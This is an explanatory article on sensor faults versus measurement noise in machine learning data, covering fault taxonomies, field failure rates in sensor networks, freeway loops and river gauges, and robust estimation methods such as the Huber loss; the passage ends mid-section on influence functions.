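# Sensor Faults and Measurement Noise in Machine Learning Data

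## How a sensor fault differs from measurement noise

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as temperature, pressure or light, into a number that never matches the quantity exactly. Some of the mismatch is *measurement noise*, the small and roughly independent errors that every working sensor makes. A *sensor fault* is a malfunction of the sensor, its power supply or its electronics that makes the readings stop tracking the quantity, or track it wrongly. Both can do harm when engineers fit a machine learning model to past readings and when they run it on live ones. The usual remedy for noise is to take more readings so that the errors cancel, but this doesn't work for most faults.

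### One thermometer

Take an outdoor thermometer that reports once a minute. Write $x_t$ for the true air temperature at minute $t$, $r_t$ for the reading and $e_t$ for the error:

$$r_t = x_t + e_t$$

While the thermometer works, $e_t$ is noise. In the textbook model, the errors have a mean of zero, a standard deviation $\sigma$ (the typical size of an error) that is small compared with the temperature changes of interest, and are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the next. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 °C and the air stays at 20 °C, the readings might be 20.1, 19.8, 20.3 and 19.9 °C. The average of $n$ such readings has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the average of a hundred has a typical error of about 0.02 °C.

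Real noise fits this description only roughly. In *Sensor Network Data Faults and Their Detection Using Bayesian Methods*, a doctoral thesis on environmental sensors, Ni (2008) calls the bell-curve model of noise convenient but not always accurate. For averaging, the shape of the curve matters less than whether the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average of $n$ readings is $\sigma^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/n)$, which never drops below $\rho\sigma^2$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the average of even a thousand readings has a standard deviation of 0.14 °C.

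If the thermometer also has a constant error of 1.5 °C in addition to its noise, the mean squared error of the average becomes $1.5^2 + \sigma^2/n$, which is 2.29 for a single reading and 2.25 for a hundred. Averaging a hundred readings removes nearly all the scatter but does not reduce the constant error.

### Eight faults and their formulas

*Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, 2009) defines a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the output when nothing is wrong with the system under observation. It sorts faults by behaviour into bias (an offset), drift, scaling, noise and hard fault (a stuck reading or a lost signal). *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017) omits scaling but adds occasional outliers and "trimming", in which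 readings go wrong beyond some limit. *From Faults to Features* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2025) merges the two lists and defines each fault as a change to a working sensor's output, which is the true signal plus noise. The table applies the combined list to the thermometer, with the air at 20 °C unless the example gives another temperature.

| Fault | Reading | Example | Departure from ordinary noise |
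|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | $x_t + b + e_t$ | $b$ = 1.5: readings gather around 21.5 | Mean error is 1.5 |
| Drift | $x_t + b(t) + e_t$ | $b$ grows by 0.01 a day: 0.3 after a month, 3.65 after a year | Mean error moves with time |
| Scaling | $a\,x_t + e_t$ | $a$ = 1.1: 22 at 20 °C, 33 at 30 °C, correct at 0 °C | Error depends on the temperature |
| Stuck-at | $c$ | $c$ = 20: correct in the afternoon, 8 too high when the night cools to 12 | Reading ignores the temperature |
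| Spike | $x_t + s_t + e_t$, with $s_t$ large for a few readings and otherwise zero | 20.1, 19.9, 34.0, 33.6, 20.2 | A few errors are huge |
| Excess noise | $x_t + \eta_t$, with the variance of $\eta_t$ far above $\sigma^2$ | Standard deviation of 3: 16.8, 23.9, 19.1 | Errors are too large, though still centred on zero |
| Saturation | the smaller of $x_t + e_t$ and a limit $u$ | $u$ = 40: air at 43 °C reads 40 | Error appears only near or above the limit and is one-sided |
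| Loss of signal | 0, an error code or nothing | 0 at 20 °C: an error of −20 | Reading holds no information about the temperature |

Averaging works much better against some of these faults than others. It reduces excess noise, but with a standard deviation of 3 °C instead of 0.2 °C, the same precision requires 225 times as many readings. A single spike of 14 °C among a hundred readings moves their average by 0.14 °C, seven times the uncertainty that ordinary noise would have left. An error code can shift the average much further. Ni shows a humidity record in which the software had written −888 for a communication problem and −999 for a data logger problem. If one −999 is included with 99 thermometer readings of 20 °C, the average is 9.8 °C. More readings from the same sensor do not correct offset, drift, stuck-at or saturation faults, which Jesus and colleagues group as systematic errors.

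The formulas don't specify when a fault starts or how long it lasts. *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a method for finding failed sensors in smart homes, gives most faults a start and a duration, and the reading is normal outside that period. Balaban and colleagues say the hardest faults to track are intermittent ones, which appear and vanish at random and can take any of the forms above. A loose wire on the thermometer might produce an hour of zeros, a day of correct readings and then another hour of zeros.

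Some faults are not in the table. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, list crosstalk, in which a sensor responds to something it shouldn't, and hysteresis, in which the reading depends on whether the quantity has been rising or falling. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) adds stretching and compression of the time axis, in which correct values may appear at the wrong times.

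Even common fault types have conflicting definitions, and the differences matter when writing a detector. Balaban and colleagues model a stuck sensor as a constant $c$ plus noise. Ni defines the same fault as an almost complete loss of variation, and gives the example of a chlorophyll sensor on a buoy in Lake Fulmor, California, whose readings had a variance of about 4,712 in the half day before it stuck and about 1.7 afterwards. A check for vanishing variance would catch that fault, but it could miss a sensor whose sensing element has failed while its electronics still produce noise, which Balaban's formula allows for.

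Balaban and colleagues collected the magnitudes of real sensor faults from the literature. Offsets ranged from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value, with a median of 20%, and drifts had reached 6% to 75% by the end of the record, with a median of 29%. Scale factors ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 2.5 to 4.8. These figures come from a handful of publications about quite different sensors because, as they point out, few recorded sensor faults exist. With so few recordings available, they simulated faults, and the slowest drift in their tests, on recordings 90 seconds long, was 0.005 °F per second, or 10 °C an hour. By comparison, they note that resistance thermometers exposed to high temperatures can drift by several degrees a year. A detector that does well in these tests has therefore not been tested on drift as slow as wear produces.

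### What the data look like and what broke

A formula describes a fault's symptom, and the same symptom can have many causes. A thermocouple measures temperature from the voltage between two joined metals. Balaban and colleagues trace offsets in its readings to a change in the reference temperature, damaged lead wires, and a failing bond that leaves the junction cooler than the surface it should measure. Long exposure to heat alters the metals and causes drift. A corroded junction can cause an offset, a scaling error, intermittent readings or complete failure.

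*Sensor Network Data Fault Types* (Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2009) uses records from sensor networks in the field to classify faults by both symptom and cause. Ni's thesis gives the full taxonomy. The "data-centric" view groups faults by how they appear in the data: outlier, spike, stuck-at, and high noise. The "system-centric" view groups them by what happened to the equipment: a calibration error, a bad connection or other hardware failure, a low battery, an environment outside the sensor's range, or clipping, in which readings saturate at the limit of the circuit that converts voltages into digital values.

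The same hardware problem can produce different patterns in the data, and different problems can produce the same pattern. A low battery can cause spikes, a stuck reading or high noise, and so can a bad connection. Two neighbouring temperature sensors at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley showed two of these patterns as their batteries ran down. Both began to fail at about the same voltage, and their readings first moved sharply away from their normal course, then stayed at one value for the rest of the deployment. Faults can therefore break independence between sensors as well as between readings. Identical devices with batteries of the same age may fail together, in which case averaging their readings offers little protection.

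Calibration errors, under which Ni puts offset, gain (scaling) and drift, have no counterpart in the data-centric list. The thermometer that reads 1.5 °C too high has an ordinary variance, ordinary daily cycles and no jumps, so its error can't be detected from its own record. Someone has to compare the readings with a neighbouring sensor, a reference instrument or a model of the local climate. In Ni's example, three carbon dioxide sensors were buried at different depths, and one reported implausible concentrations for most of the record. It still recorded the same spike as the other two, but its offset changed over time, and it eventually returned to normal.

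Knowing the cause also helps in deciding what to do with the readings. Ni would keep miscalibrated data, because a proper calibration formula may recover the true values, and would keep clipped data as a bound. Two light sensors in the Berkeley laboratory reached a maximum of exactly 1847.36 in the middle of each day, so the light then was at least that strong. Ni hesitates to call clipping a fault, since the sensor is working as designed. Data from a bad connection or a dying battery are mostly not worth keeping.

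*Generic Sensor Failure Modeling for Cooperative Systems* criticizes Ni and colleagues for describing the fault types in this taxonomy in words and never defining a general failure model. Borhani and colleagues have since written equations for a very similar list of symptoms, but equations for the causes are harder to find. For cameras, laser scanners and radar, whose output is an image or a cloud of points, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) starts from causes instead: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Different causes can produce similar symptoms there too. In the accompanying software for simulating faults, one routine for laser scanners covers rain, fog and other scattering because they look alike in the data.

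### Faults, outliers and two kinds of noise

An *outlier* is a reading far from what the other data lead one to expect, whatever its cause. A fault is a problem with the equipment, and either can occur without the other. A −999 in a temperature record is an outlier produced by a fault. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C on a mild afternoon is faulty, but none of its readings is an outlier. A working thermometer records many outliers during a heat wave that takes a temperate town to 43 °C. (Ni and Borhani and colleagues use "outlier" more narrowly, for a single isolated bad reading, and use "spike" for a run of several.)

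Whether a reading counts as an outlier also depends on what it is compared with. When the air cools to 12 °C at night, the stuck thermometer's 20 °C is unremarkable against its own past month but stands out against a second thermometer across the yard. Borhani and colleagues base their method on the observation that many faults cause no large deviation in any single sensor and show up only as a broken relation between sensors. In the heat wave, by contrast, the readings stand out against the past month, but the thermometers agree with each other.

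Some readings can't be classified as a fault or an event until someone specifies what the sensor was supposed to measure. Jesus and colleagues imagine a light sensor that takes a reading just as a camera flash goes off. The sensor measures the flash correctly, but the value is useless as a record of the room's lighting. Ni cites a similar suspected case in which direct sun heated temperature sensors through packaging that let infrared light in, so they reported their own temperature, which was higher than the air's.

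In practice, nobody knows the true temperature, so Ni treats a fault as a deviation from an expected model. Ni concedes that without a model of the interesting events, only human intervention can separate a fault from an event. Balaban and colleagues tested an actuator in which friction from a damaged screw raised the temperature of the nut, and an offset in the nut's thermometer raised the reading in the same way. They needed other measurements, such as vibration, to tell the two apart. Jombo and colleagues consider distinguishing sensor faults from machine faults the most significant challenge in the field.

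Some work on learning does not separate sensor faults from other unusual data. *Learning to classify with possible sensor failures* (Xie, Nasrabadi and Hero, 2015) counts as anomalous any observation that was corrupted, mismeasured or misrecorded, that comes from the wrong environment, or that occurs too rarely to be useful in training. This definition is reasonable for a classifier that will face only typical cases. It would be a poor one for a model meant to forecast electricity demand during heat waves, because it would group readings from a broken thermometer with the heat-wave days, which are the most valuable in the record.

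The word "noise" is confusing because it names both the error of a healthy sensor and one of the ways a sensor fails. Jombo and colleagues put both under the heading "erratic (or noise) fault", which covers random fluctuation in the output and a variance well above the usual value. Jesus and colleagues define a noise failure as a permanent random deviation but set no minimum size, so on a strict reading every sensor is faulty. Balaban and colleagues give a formula for a noise fault that contains only noise, without the true signal. Brandt and colleagues keep the signal and require a variance much greater than that of a working sensor. The table uses their definition and calls the fault *excess noise*.

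The difference affects whether data are worth keeping. Ni shows two noisy sensors from a study of cold air draining through a valley. One sensor's readings scattered widely around its neighbours' temperatures, so they were still useful. The other's readings scattered and also failed to follow its neighbours', and Ni would allow them to be discarded. Experiments can also blur the distinction. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with ten types of simulated failure, rescales each sensor's readings to a standard deviation of 1 and then adds noise with a standard deviation between 0.15 and 3. For a thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C over the record, the added noise ranges from 0.3 °C, hardly more than its normal noise of 0.2 °C, to 6 °C.

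### Faults in the training data and faults in use

Suppose a model estimates a building's daily heating demand from outdoor thermometer readings. An algorithm fits the model to *training data*, which are pairs of past thermometer readings and metered demand. The fitted model then estimates demand from new thermometer readings, its *inputs in use*, with no meter to check the estimates. A model like this, which estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from the readings of other sensors, is called a *virtual sensor*. A *training-time fault* corrupts the training data, and a *prediction-time fault* corrupts the inputs in use. The meter is also a sensor, but here it can cause only training-time faults because the fitted model doesn't use its readings.

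Xie and colleagues cross the two possibilities and assign each combination its own methods:

| | Clean training data | Faulty training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean inputs in use** | Ordinary learning algorithms | Robust training, which limits the influence of bad data |
| **Faulty inputs in use** | Anomaly detection, which flags bad inputs | Domain adaptation and transfer learning, which adjust a model to data unlike those it learned from |

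"Clean" in this table means free of faults; the ordinary noise is always there.

The combinations need separate treatment because the effect of an offset depends on whether it is present in training, in use, or both. Suppose the true winter demand is 100 kilowatt-hours a day minus 3 for every degree, there is no noise, and the thermometer reads 1.5 °C too high. If the offset is present only in the training data, perhaps because a technician repaired the thermometer before the model went live, the fitted rule becomes 104.5 minus 3 per degree, and every estimate is 4.5 kilowatt-hours too high. If the offset is present only in use, every estimate is 4.5 too low. If the same offset is present throughout, the errors cancel and the estimates are exactly right, because the model has learned how demand relates to the faulty readings. The estimates become wrong if someone replaces the thermometer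 with an accurate one, or if the offset drifts from its value in the training period.

Engineers can also identify and remove faults more easily in training data than when the model is in use. A training record is complete, so if a thermometer stuck at 20 °C one afternoon, the engineer can see the flat line and delete the whole stretch. In use, the first stuck reading looks identical to a good one, and the engineer often cannot delete it anyway because the model has to return an estimate immediately. The "anomaly detection" entry in the table therefore covers only half of the task. A detector can raise an alarm about the thermometer, but the model still has to estimate the building's heating demand, which requires either a substitute for the bad input or a model that tolerates it.

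In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt and colleagues deliberately corrupt sensor readings with offsets, added noise and constant values, and train a model to reconstruct the originals. Although this corruption enters during training, it is not a training-time fault, because they still have the true readings and use them as the target. They want the model to withstand faults that occur later, when it is in use and nobody has the true readings.

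## Field records: how often deployed sensors fail and what they report

In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2010) examined the records of four wireless sensor networks to find out how often deployed sensors fail. They counted three kinds of fault: spikes that last a single reading, excess noise, and stuck-at faults whose constant value lies far above or below the normal range. They left out calibration errors, so a thermometer that read 1.5 °C too high throughout would count as healthy.

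### Four ways to find a fault

Nobody had marked the faulty readings in these records, so Sharma and colleagues had to find them. They compared four kinds of detector.

The simplest detection method is a pair of rules. The first flags a spike when two successive readings differ by more than a threshold. The second computes the standard deviation over a window of readings and flags excess noise if it is above a threshold, or a stuck sensor if it is exactly zero. The rules need no training, but the window and thresholds are hard to choose. In a fault-free record from a lake, the standard deviations of 1,000-reading windows clustered around several values, and a threshold set at the wrong one would have flagged good data.

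Another detector estimates each sensor's reading from a neighbour's. If $r_2$ is the neighbour's reading, the estimate for sensor 1 is

$$\hat r_1 = m_1 + \frac{c_{12}}{v_2}\,(r_2 - m_2)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two sensors' average readings, $c_{12}$ is their covariance and $v_2$ is the variance of the neighbour's readings, all taken from a training period. Suppose two thermometers both average 20 °C and the ratio $c_{12}/v_2$ is 0.9. When the neighbour reads 25 °C, the estimate is 24.5 °C, and a reading of 31 °C from sensor 1 is suspect. On 11,678 lake readings without spikes, this method flagged only one.

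The forecasting detector uses the sensor's own past. It is a seasonal ARIMA model, a standard tool for series that repeat daily or yearly. With $s$ readings in a day, its forecast is roughly

$$\hat r_t = r_{t-1} + (r_{t-s} - r_{t-s-1})$$

or the last reading plus the change at the same time yesterday, with corrections for earlier forecast errors. Sharma and colleagues ran it one step ahead, which suits spikes, and also an hour or a day ahead, which they expected to suit longer faults.

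The last detector is a hidden Markov model. In this model, the sensor is always in one of a few unobserved states, such as day, night, spike, excess noise or stuck. Each state has its own probabilities for its readings and for the next state. An algorithm finds the most likely sequence of states for a series of readings, which gives both the type of fault and its time. Training the model requires examples of faults, so Sharma and colleagues added artificial ones to clean data.

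They also tested the detectors on artificial faults. When they added noise with 1.5 or 3 times the readings' own standard deviation, the rules, the neighbour method and the Markov model detected all of it, although the Markov model could not be trained on bursts of only 100 readings. When the noise had half the readings' standard deviation and lasted more than six hours, the neighbour method found 23% of the faulty readings and the Markov model found 71%. A count of field faults made with these detectors will therefore miss many of the weak ones.

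### How much of each record was faulty

The four networks consisted of small battery-powered units, which engineers call motes, or of larger stations and buoys.

| Network | Record | Share of readings with faults | Main faults | Detectors they could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SensorScope | 64 weather stations, temperature every 30 seconds for six months | About 0.01% | Spikes | All four |
| Intel laboratory, Berkeley | 54 motes, temperature about every 30 seconds for five weeks in 2004 | 20–25% | Excess noise and stuck-at | Rules, forecasts, Markov model |
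| Great Duck Island | 15 motes, light, humidity and pressure every five minutes for three months | About 0.05% for light, less for the others | Spikes | Rules, neighbours |
| Lake Fulmor | 9 buoys, chlorophyll every 10 seconds for a day | Up to 35% at the worst buoy | Excess noise and stuck-at | Rules |

The share of faulty readings ranges from one in ten thousand to one in three, so a single fault rate for all sensors would not mean much. The share also varies within a network. Some SensorScope stations had no spikes, while one had them in more than 0.07% of its readings. At Lake Fulmor, the board that converts voltages into digital values failed on four of the nine buoys, and one of them reported four to five times the actual chlorophyll concentration.

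The type of fault explains much of the difference. A spike spoils one reading, but a stuck or noisy sensor keeps producing bad readings until someone repairs it or the experiment ends, so one such fault can corrupt more readings than months of spikes.

These percentages also count only the readings that arrived. Only about half of the Berkeley readings reached the base station. On Great Duck Island, just 15 of the 30 motes reported over the full three months, and each of those 15 lost more than 60% of its readings on at least 18 days. Because of these gaps, Sharma and colleagues could not run the forecasts or train the Markov model on the Great Duck Island data. In both networks, missing readings were a bigger problem than wrong ones, and nobody can tell how many of the missing readings would have been wrong.

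### The motes that failed together

The two Berkeley sensors that failed as their batteries ran down were part of a network-wide failure in the last few days of the deployment, when the motes' batteries ran out at about the same time.

This ruled out the neighbour method, which relies on faults at different sensors being unrelated. If the ratio in the formula above is 1 and both thermometers fail and read 100 °C, the estimate for sensor 1 is also 100 °C, so the error is zero and the detector flags nothing. If the neighbour fails first, the detector flags the sensor that still works. The method did catch all six isolated spikes in the same record, which is the kind of fault it suits. A majority vote among the motes would have the same problem, since it depends on most of the sensors being right.

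Sharma and colleagues are inconsistent about whether faults were correlated. In their introduction they report "no spatial or temporal correlation among faults", but in their conclusions they make an exception for the Berkeley laboratory, and in their summary table they describe its faults as "spatiotemporally correlated". Most networks had unrelated faults, but most of the faulty readings came from Berkeley. SensorScope's 64 stations each recorded more than 500,000 temperatures, so a fault rate of 0.01% comes to roughly 3,200 bad readings. The Berkeley motes returned about two million readings, judging by the five motes with published totals, and a fifth of those, or about 400,000, were faulty.

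Even the remaining networks may have some shared faults. Four buoys on the same lake, all with the same defective kind of board, had faults within the same 24 hours. This looks like a common hardware weakness, although Sharma and colleagues don't treat it that way. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* also cites an episode from Ni and colleagues in which every thermistor (a temperature-sensitive resistor) in a group was faulty at once.

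### What the detectors caught

SensorScope was the only network where all four kinds of detector could run. The published scores leave out the rule-based detectors, which had helped produce the reference labels. The last two columns convert the results into counts per million readings, about 100 of which would be spikes.

| Detector | Spikes caught | False alarms, as a share of all readings | Spikes caught per million readings | False alarms per million readings |
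|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 35.3% | Under 0.01% | 35 | Under 100 |
| Neighbour estimate | 69.8% | 0.01% | 70 | 100 |
| Forecast, one step ahead | 96.7% | 0.02% | 97 | 200 |
| Forecast, one hour ahead | 76.7% | 3% | 77 | 30,000 |
| Flagged by any detector | 98.9% | 3% | 99 | 30,000 |
| Flagged by every detector | 25% | Under 0.01% | 25 | Under 100 |

One-step forecasting did best by a wide margin, yet about two in three of the readings it flagged were good. Spikes are so rare that even a tiny false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. Flagging 200 good readings in a million is usually acceptable to someone cleaning a training set, but not to an operator who has to send a technician after every alarm.

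The 96.7% should also be read with some caution because SensorScope had no true record of its faults. Sharma and colleagues made the reference labels by visual inspection and with their own spike rule. That rule and the one-step forecast both react to sudden jumps between consecutive readings, so some of their agreement comes from this similarity. The score also leaves out any fault that both visual inspection and the rule missed.

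The tests with artificial faults had suggested a different ranking. In those tests, one-step forecasting raised far more false alarms on spikes than the rules, the neighbour estimates or the Markov model, and the Markov model missed the fewest weak spikes. On real spikes, the Markov model caught barely a third. The comparison is imperfect because most of the artificial tests used lake data while the forecasting tests used a SensorScope station, but it is a reason to distrust a detector's score on simulated faults until someone has tested the detector on real ones.

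Forecasting failed on the long Berkeley faults. Even the day-ahead version, which did better there than the shorter forecasts, missed two-thirds of the faulty readings, though it caught 90% of those on the first day. Once a thermometer sticks at 100 °C, the one-step forecast soon settles near 100 because it is based on the latest readings, so only the first few faulty readings stand out. A day-ahead forecast still uses good readings during the first day, so it can detect the fault for longer. By the second day, however, it is based on faulty readings too, and its predictions match the fault. The standard-deviation rule and the Markov model don't depend on recent readings being good, and both did much better on this record.

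A longer forecast doesn't always catch more faults either. On six hours of strong artificial noise, forecasting an hour ahead caught 33% of the faulty readings, and forecasting six hours ahead caught fewer. Uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast, so the threshold has to be higher, and most of the noisy readings fall below it. When Sharma and colleagues added a constant error of 20 to the same noise, the six-hour forecast caught all the faulty readings.

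### Freeway detectors in California

A much larger record comes from California's transport department, Caltrans, which counts vehicles with loops of wire buried in the freeway. Its Performance Measurement System (PeMS) tests every loop's data each midnight. A working loop should deliver 2,880 half-minute samples a day, and PeMS marks it as failed if too few arrive, too many are zero or implausibly high, or the same value keeps repeating. Rajagopal and Varaiya (2007) found in *Health of California's Loop Detector System* that only 60% of the network gave reliable measurements on a typical day in 2005.

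The situation has not improved everywhere since. *Dim traffic sensors dull how 'smart' freeways are* (Pritchard, 2013) reports that about 9,000 of the state's 27,000 sensors did not work. By the end of June 2025, only 23.2% of the loops in Los Angeles and Ventura counties were in good condition (Caltrans, *District 07 Mobility Performance Report*, 2025), compared with 52.7% around San Francisco Bay (Caltrans, *District 04 Mobility Performance Report*, 2025) and 96.1% on the Central Coast (Caltrans, *District 05 Mobility Performance Report*, 2025). These loops belong to the same agency and do the same job, so the gap is probably due more to upkeep than to the sensors themselves. Rajagopal and Varaiya suspected the same of the differences they found between districts.

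These percentages aren't directly comparable with SensorScope's 0.01%. PeMS classifies each loop's data a whole day at a time, so a loop that drops out for part of a day can lose the full day. Many of the failures PeMS records are also loops that sent no data, which Sharma and colleagues didn't count.

Some loops stop reporting at the same time because they share equipment. The loops at one location feed a single roadside controller, and up to 20 controllers can use the same telephone line. Two of the ten PeMS diagnoses cover these shared outages, one for when no loop on the controller is reporting and the other for when no loop on the line is. Rajagopal and Varaiya plotted every sensor in a district against time and saw days on which many sensors sent nothing at once. Permanent failures usually affected only some of a controller's loops. In the Bay Area, about 600 controllers had permanently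 lost some of their loops, and about 100 had lost all of them.

Theft is another possible common cause. Caltrans (2014) blamed stolen copper wire, ageing detectors and construction for missing its target of 70% working detectors. Yazdani (2024), in *Assessment of Copper Theft in Caltrans District 7 Electrical Systems*, still described wire theft in the Los Angeles district as pervasive. It is unclear how much of the 2025 figure theft accounts for.

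### The share depends on the test

Rajagopal and Varaiya show how much a fault rate calculated from the same data can depend on definitions. One PeMS diagnosis is "insufficient data", which can mean a damaged controller card or packets lost in transmission. If these cases are counted as sensor faults, no Bay Area loop worked throughout 2006. If they are counted as network faults, and each loop is assumed to keep its last known state during the outage, 40% did. In San Diego and Imperial counties, the share rises from 44% to 79%.

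PeMS doesn't test accuracy. A loop can miss one car in ten and still pass if its counts look reasonable, and Rajagopal and Varaiya expected the network to do significantly worse if accuracy were tested. Caltrans crews made 9,310 roadside visits over a year and recorded whether they had fixed each loop. Among the loops that had never worked before the visit and that crews reported as fixed, only 40% in the Bay Area and 24% in the Los Angeles district then worked for two days or more.

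A low failure count can be just as misleading. *PurpleAir* units are cheap outdoor fine-particle monitors that many households own. *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025) screened a year of data from 1,015 of them in California and excluded only two, or 0.2%. But it excluded a unit completely only if all of the unit's temperature readings were unreliable. It also checked whether each unit's two measurement channels agreed, which can expose a fault in one channel but not an error that both share.

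Researchers who want better labels usually have to make them by hand. In *Traffic sensor health monitoring using spatiotemporal graphical modeling*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied ten radar sensors on an Iowa freeway and sorted good data from bad using manual inspection and images from the field. An existing automatic check calculates average vehicle length from speed, traffic volume and the share of time a vehicle is in front of the sensor. The result should fall between 10 and 75 feet. This check would not catch a radar that missed every second vehicle, because the volume and the occupied time would both halve, leaving the calculated length unchanged.

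The alternative is to damage a sensor deliberately and run it beside a good one. Attarha and Förster (2024), in *Sensing the Unknowns*, heated a carbon dioxide sensor to speed up its ageing, let soil and debris build up on a cheap temperature and humidity sensor, and compared an old sensor of that type with a new one. The degraded humidity sensor's readings did not fit the textbook formulas for an offset or a drift alone, and Attarha and Förster recommend simulating offset, scaling and noise together. They labelled a reading as faulty if it fell outside the manufacturer's stated accuracy, which was ±2 °C for temperature, so the thermometer with the 1.5 °C offset would also have passed this test. Experiments like this come much closer to the true values than field records do, but they can't supply a failure rate because the experimenters decided which sensors would fail.

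### Sensors lost to the event they measure

The causes of faults described so far, such as batteries running down, have little to do with the quantity measured. Other faults are linked to that quantity, so they affect particular readings instead of being scattered over the record. Attarha and Förster note that prolonged heat can permanently change a thermistor's resistance, so hot conditions can damage the sensor that measures them. On US Route 101 in the Bay Area, Rajagopal and Varaiya found more permanently dead loop detectors in the outer lanes, where trucks drive, and suggest that heavy traffic wears them out.

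When Hurricane Helene struck the southeastern United States in September 2024, floodwater destroyed many US Geological Survey (USGS) river gauges, and wind and debris damaged others. A week later, USGS (2024) reported that at least 34 sites had set provisional flood records in the storm. A field team confirmed that the gauge on the Nolichucky River at Embreeville, Tennessee, was completely destroyed, according to a USGS (2024) notice. The water also overtopped or destroyed simpler gauges for recording flood crests, according to the same notice. In 2017, Hurricane Irma damaged or destroyed 126 gauges in Florida and Hurricane Maria damaged 84 in Puerto Rico, by USGS's count.

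The gauge on the French Broad River at Asheville, North Carolina, survived Hurricane Helene long enough to record 24.67 feet, which beat a record from 1916. USGS's *Equipment Repair and Replacement from Hurricanes Florence and Michael* shows that those two hurricanes damaged or destroyed only 13 gauges in total. These counts don't include how many gauges were in the path of the water, so they don't give the probability that a gauge fails in a flood. They do show that gauges fail in clusters, when their readings are most needed.

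The usual measures of data quality don't reveal this problem to someone fitting a model to such a record. A gauge that is out of action for three days in twenty years has worked 99.96% of the time, but if the largest flood came on those days, the training data contain nothing above the level at which the gauge broke. Filling the gap can make the data worse. If the last reading before the failure is 12 feet, the river crests at 30 feet, and the first reading after the repair is 4 feet, a straight line between the two readings shows a gentle fall in the water level during the largest flood.

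Surveyors can recover some of the data lost when a river gauge fails. After Hurricane Helene, USGS crews used high-water marks at Newport, Tennessee, to estimate that the Pigeon River peaked at 29.72 feet, more than 8 feet above the 1902 record. These marks show only the peak, and a model that forecasts the river hour by hour also has to learn from the hours when the water was rising.

The same failures remove a model's inputs while it is in use. On 4 July 2025, during flash flood emergencies in central Texas, a USGS (2025) notice listed one gauge, on the Guadalupe River at Hunt, as not reporting, and crews could not access the site. A flood model that relied on that gauge would have lacked its data during the flood.

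## Theory: fitting a model to data that contain faults

Most fitting algorithms choose the parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors. Squaring the errors causes much of the trouble when the data include a broken sensor's readings, but there is a good reason to do it.

Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be readings of a constant temperature $\mu$, with independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability density of a single error $e$ is proportional to $\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$. Independent densities multiply, so the density of the whole record is proportional to

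$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n (r_i-\mu)^2\right)$$

The value of $\mu$ that makes the record most probable is the average of the readings, because the average minimizes the sum of squares. Minimizing the sum of squares also makes the record most probable when the output of a line or a neural network replaces $\mu$. With Gaussian noise, no unbiased estimate of $\mu$ has a smaller variance than the average.

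### A room at 20 degrees

Take 100 readings of a room at 20 °C, with noise of 0.5 °C, and suppose the sensor was stuck at 122 for five of them. The average is

$$\frac{95 \times 20 + 5 \times 122}{100} = 25.1$$

None of the 100 readings is near 25.1 °C. Under the Gaussian formula, an error of 102 degrees is about $10^{9037}$ times less likely than no error, so least squares puts the estimate 5.1 degrees away from each of the 95 good readings to get slightly closer to the five bad ones. This reduces the sum of squares from about 52,000 at 20 °C to 49,400 at 25.1 °C.

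If the sensor keeps sticking 5% of the time, collecting more data averages out the noise but leaves the error of 5.1 °C, just as it leaves the thermometer's constant offset.

The median is much closer to the true value, at about 20.03 °C. The five faulty readings are at the top of the sorted list, so the middle of the list is the point with 50 of the 95 good readings below it. For Gaussian noise, that point is 0.066 standard deviations above the true value. The median would be the same if the sensor had stuck at 1,000 °C or 22 °C, because it depends only on which side of the middle a reading falls.

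The median protects against faults, but it is less precise than the average when the data contain only Gaussian noise. Its variance is then about $\pi\sigma^2/2n$, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for the average, so the median needs about 57% more data for the same precision.

Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, introduced estimators that lie between the two. The *Huber loss* is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

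$$\rho(e) = \begin{cases} e^2/2 & \text{if } |e| \le c \\ c\,(|e| - c/2) & \text{if } |e| > c \end{cases}$$

The Huber loss is the best-known *robust loss*, a penalty that grows more slowly than the square of the error. Its derivative $\psi(e)$, which measures how strongly a reading influences the estimate, equals the error up to the threshold $c$ and stays at $c$ beyond it. The usual threshold is $1.345\sigma$. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) gives the efficiency of this choice as 95%, so on clean readings it needs about 5% more data than the average to be equally precise. For the room, the Huber estimate is 20.04 °C.

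*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) describes another way to arrive at the same loss in regression. Each reading gets its own unknown offset $\gamma_i$, and the fit minimizes the squared errors that remain plus a penalty of $c|\gamma_i|$ for each offset. Most offsets come out as exactly zero, and the few large ones belong to the suspect readings.

### Contamination, influence and breakdown

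To compare estimators on more than one example, statisticians need a model of bad data. The standard one is Huber's *contamination model*, in which readings come from the distribution

$$F_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon H$$

where $F$ is the distribution of good readings, $H$ is any distribution at all, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad data. In the room, $F$ is a bell curve around 20 °C, $H$ puts everything at 122, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) spells out the mechanism: for each reading separately, a biased coin decides whether it is good or bad. Real faults often violate that independence.

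The *influence function* measures what a very small amount of contamination at one value $x$ does to an estimate $T$:

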